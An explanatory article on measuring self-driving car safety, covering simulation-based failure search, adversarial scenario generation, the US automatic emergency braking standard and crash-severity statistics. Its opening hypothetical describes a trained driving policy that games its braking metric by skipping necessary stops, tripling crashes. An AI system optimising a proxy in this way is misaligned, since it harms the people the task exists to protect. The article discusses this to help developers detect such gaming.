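A hypothetical car starts with the rates on California's local roads, 30,000 hard brakes and about 7.5 crashes per million miles. Training halves the hard braking, but only because the car no longer brakes hard when the chance of a crash without braking is about one in 1,000. Skipping those 15,000 hard brakes adds 15 crashes per million miles, which triples the crash rate to 22.5. A developer who relied on Virginia's coefficient would have predicted a 15% fall to 6.4. The reward function would favour this change if its penalty for one collision were smaller than its penalty for 1,000 hard brakes.

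The figures are invented, but they show why a developer can't apply a relationship observed in human drivers to a policy trained on the same measure. The data from Li and colleagues describe ordinary drivers, so they can't show how large the problem is in practice.

A developer can guard against it by tracking a second measure that the policy wasn't trained on. If hard braking falls and close passes rise, the car is probably skipping necessary stops. The deceleration a car needs to stop in time, described earlier, is also useful. Both measures must come from a source other than the car's own perception, since a car that never detects a pedestrian will record neither a hard brake nor a close pass. If the developer keeps choosing the software version with the best score on the second measure, that measure gradually becomes a target too.

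### Searching for failures in simulation

In simulation, a developer can search for conditions that produce rare events instead of waiting for them. Chang and colleagues did this with the rules in *ScenicRules*. They wrote 200 scenes of ordinary traffic and used collision reports filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles to write 27 near-accident scenes. Each scene is a short program that gives ranges instead of fixed values for quantities such as another car's speed. For each scene, the search tries 30 sets of values and uses the results so far to choose each new set.

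Each run is scored in two ways. The binary criterion counts a run as a failure if the car breaks any rule. The graded criterion, called the error value, is the sum of the weights of the broken rules. A rule's weight is 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, so breaking one rule always adds more to the error value than breaking all the lower-priority rules together.

In the paper's small example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that collides and passes too close on the right breaks the rules with weights 8 and 1, for an error value of 9. The researchers then scale this value so that 0 means the car broke no rules and 1 means it broke all of them.

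They tested a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained with PPO.

| Scenes | Planner | Runs with any broken rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
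| Ordinary, vehicles only | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians or cyclists | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The binary criterion marked 77% to 99% of runs as failures, so it did little to distinguish good driving from bad. In scenes with only vehicles, the PPO policy failed about 97% of runs in both ordinary and near-accident scenes, but its average error value nearly doubled from the first to the second. The rule-based planner's binary failure rate rose in near-accident scenes, but its error value rose much more, to nearly four times its level in ordinary traffic.

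The last two rows don't fit this pattern. With pedestrians or cyclists present, the PPO policy had a lower error value in near-accident scenes than in ordinary ones. The policy may have handled those scenes well, or scenes based on other cars' accidents may not have been difficult for it. With only 27 near-accident scenes in total, a few easy ones could also have lowered the average.

These percentages do not estimate how often the planners would fail on a road, because the search looks for scenarios in which they fail. The error value also does not measure how badly the car breaks a rule, so a scrape and a high-speed crash receive the same value if they break the same rules.

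A list of the broken rules is more useful to a developer than either number. In one scene, the tested car drives straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. Depending on the starting values, the tested car either fails to yield and hits the other car, or swerves to avoid a collision and leaves the road. The first failure calls for earlier braking and the second for better emergency steering. Across the tests, the search found hundreds of different combinations of broken rules.

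### How a graded score guides the search

A search for crashes needs feedback from runs that don't end in one. Suppose the tested car crashes only when the other car's speed is in the top thirtieth of its range and the starting gap is in the shortest twentieth. One random run in 600 would end in a crash, and 30 random runs would have about a 5% chance of including one. If the score is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, nearly every run scores 0, so the results don't show which speeds and gaps to try next.

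A graded score can guide the search toward collisions. If the score is the smallest gap between the two cars, it might be 8 metres in one run and 5 metres in a run with a faster oncoming car. The search can then try higher speeds, and later do the same with the starting gap. Chang and colleagues used a multi-armed bandit, a method that spends more of its attempts on options that have worked well so far while still trying others. Even their error value, which counts only broken rules, can guide the search, because a run that breaks the clearance rule scores higher than one that breaks nothing, and parameter values that produce close passes are often near those that produce collisions.

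A badly scaled score can steer the search toward the wrong scenarios. Suppose a developer adds the car's speed above the limit, in km/h, to its shortfall in clearance, in metres. Driving 20 km/h over the limit on an empty road scores 20, while passing a cyclist with 0.5 metres of clearance, when the rule requires 2 metres, scores 1.5. The search will concentrate on empty roads and may use up its 30 runs without bringing the car near a cyclist.

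Even a well-scaled score can reward the wrong thing. If faster collisions score higher, the search can make another vehicle swerve into the tested car at the last moment. No driver could have avoided such a crash, so testers learn little about the tested car from it, despite its high score.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a system that trains a policy to control a vehicle near the one being tested. The policy aims to cause collisions that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. CARS identifies these collisions using a mathematical model of such a driver, prescribed by a United Nations regulation on automated driving.

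Under that model, 88.7% of the collisions CARS produced in urban scenes were avoidable, about twice the share for the best competing method. The competing methods were not designed for this test, so CARS had an advantage. Under two other driver models, the share was 79.7% and 97.1%, which suggests that the high share doesn't depend on a single definition of careful driving, although the exact figure varies with the definition. In roundabouts the share fell to 57.5%. The researchers link this to the curved paths there, where a model driver that only brakes has fewer ways to avoid a collision.

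"Avoidable" is a binary label, but CARS also grades avoidable collisions by how hard the model driver would have had to brake. This separates crashes that gentle braking would have prevented from those that only an emergency stop would have prevented. A developer would presumably want to fix the first kind before the second.

### The US emergency braking rule

Regulators often prefer pass-or-fail tests because a carmaker can tell exactly what it has to achieve. For example, the current US standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to avoid any contact with a test vehicle ahead or a pedestrian dummy. In one set of tests, the car approaches a stopped vehicle at 10 to 80 km/h and has to brake without help from the driver. In another, it follows 12 to 40 metres behind a vehicle that brakes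 at 0.3 to 0.5 g.

The standard also tests for false activation, because a car that braked at every shadow would pass if avoiding contact were the only requirement. In these tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. One test uses a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches.

The no-contact requirement does not measure how severe a failure is. A car that slows from 80 to 10 km/h before touching the vehicle ahead has lost more than 98% of its kinetic energy, but it fails just like a car that never brakes. Carmakers asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. They also asked it to accept five successes in seven runs, since results vary from run to run.

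In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA refused requests to allow low-speed contact and to pass cars that avoided contact in five of seven runs, because it judged that avoiding contact in every run was practicable and necessary for safety. There is a good argument for requiring all seven runs to be free of contact. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would have an 85% chance of passing a five-out-of-seven test, but only a 21% chance of completing seven runs without contact. The case against allowing low-speed contact is weaker when the car hits another vehicle than when it hits a pedestrian, because even a slow car can knock a pedestrian down.

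According to NHTSA, the rule also doesn't dictate when or how hard a car brakes, provided it avoids contact. A car therefore passes whether it brakes violently at the last moment and stops ten centimetres short or stops smoothly with five metres to spare. The difference would matter on a wet road, but the standard specifies testing on a dry one.

The false-activation limit has a similar gap. Unneeded braking at 0.24 g passes, although it slows the car by more than 5 mph every second. The tests also cover only a few of the situations that can cause false alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained of braking triggered by overpass shadows and by guardrails on bends. Those complaints concern heavy trucks, which this standard doesn't cover, but they show how varied the triggers can be.

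The standard gives no partial credit, so a car that narrowly misses one requirement is as illegal to sell as a car that misses them all. This has affected the timetable for the standard, which is due to apply to most new cars from 1 September 2029 and to those from small manufacturers a year later. An industry group challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

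In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the dates to 2031 and 2032 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The change is still open to public comment, despite the headline. Early tests of 2025 models had shown that cars didn't consistently avoid contact at high speeds or in poor light. In 2024 the agency had been more optimistic, citing insurance-industry tests at 70 km/h in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year.

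A graded standard could have required a minimum reduction in impact speed at first and no contact later. This would have brought part of the benefit sooner, but it would also have allowed some collisions that the better systems already avoid.

### Crash rates by severity

Companies that operate driverless cars can count real crashes. Waymo compares its robotaxis with human drivers on several classes of crash, including those with any reported injury, those in which an airbag deployed, and those with a serious injury or worse. Each class is binary, but together they form a coarse grading that shows whether a fleet's crashes tend to be mild or severe.

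A single total of injury crashes would not show a drop in severity. If a software update caused ten crashes to result in minor injuries instead of serious ones, the total would stay the same, but the number of crashes with serious injuries would fall by ten.

None of the three classes shows who caused a crash, and each has other limitations. "Any reported injury" counts a bruise the same as a death, and it depends on whether people report minor injuries, which they may do more readily after a crash with a robotaxi. Airbag deployment is easier to verify, but it depends on the vehicle's design, and a car can seriously injure a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. "Serious injury or worse" covers the harm that matters most but doesn't separate a broken leg from a death.

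The most serious classes also take the longest to measure. If a fleet has had 100 injury crashes, its rate is known to within about 20%. If four of the 100 were serious, the true average number of serious crashes over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten. A company could get a steadier figure by combining all the classes into one score weighted by severity. But the score would depend on the weights, and someone who disagreed with them couldn't recover the separate rates from it.
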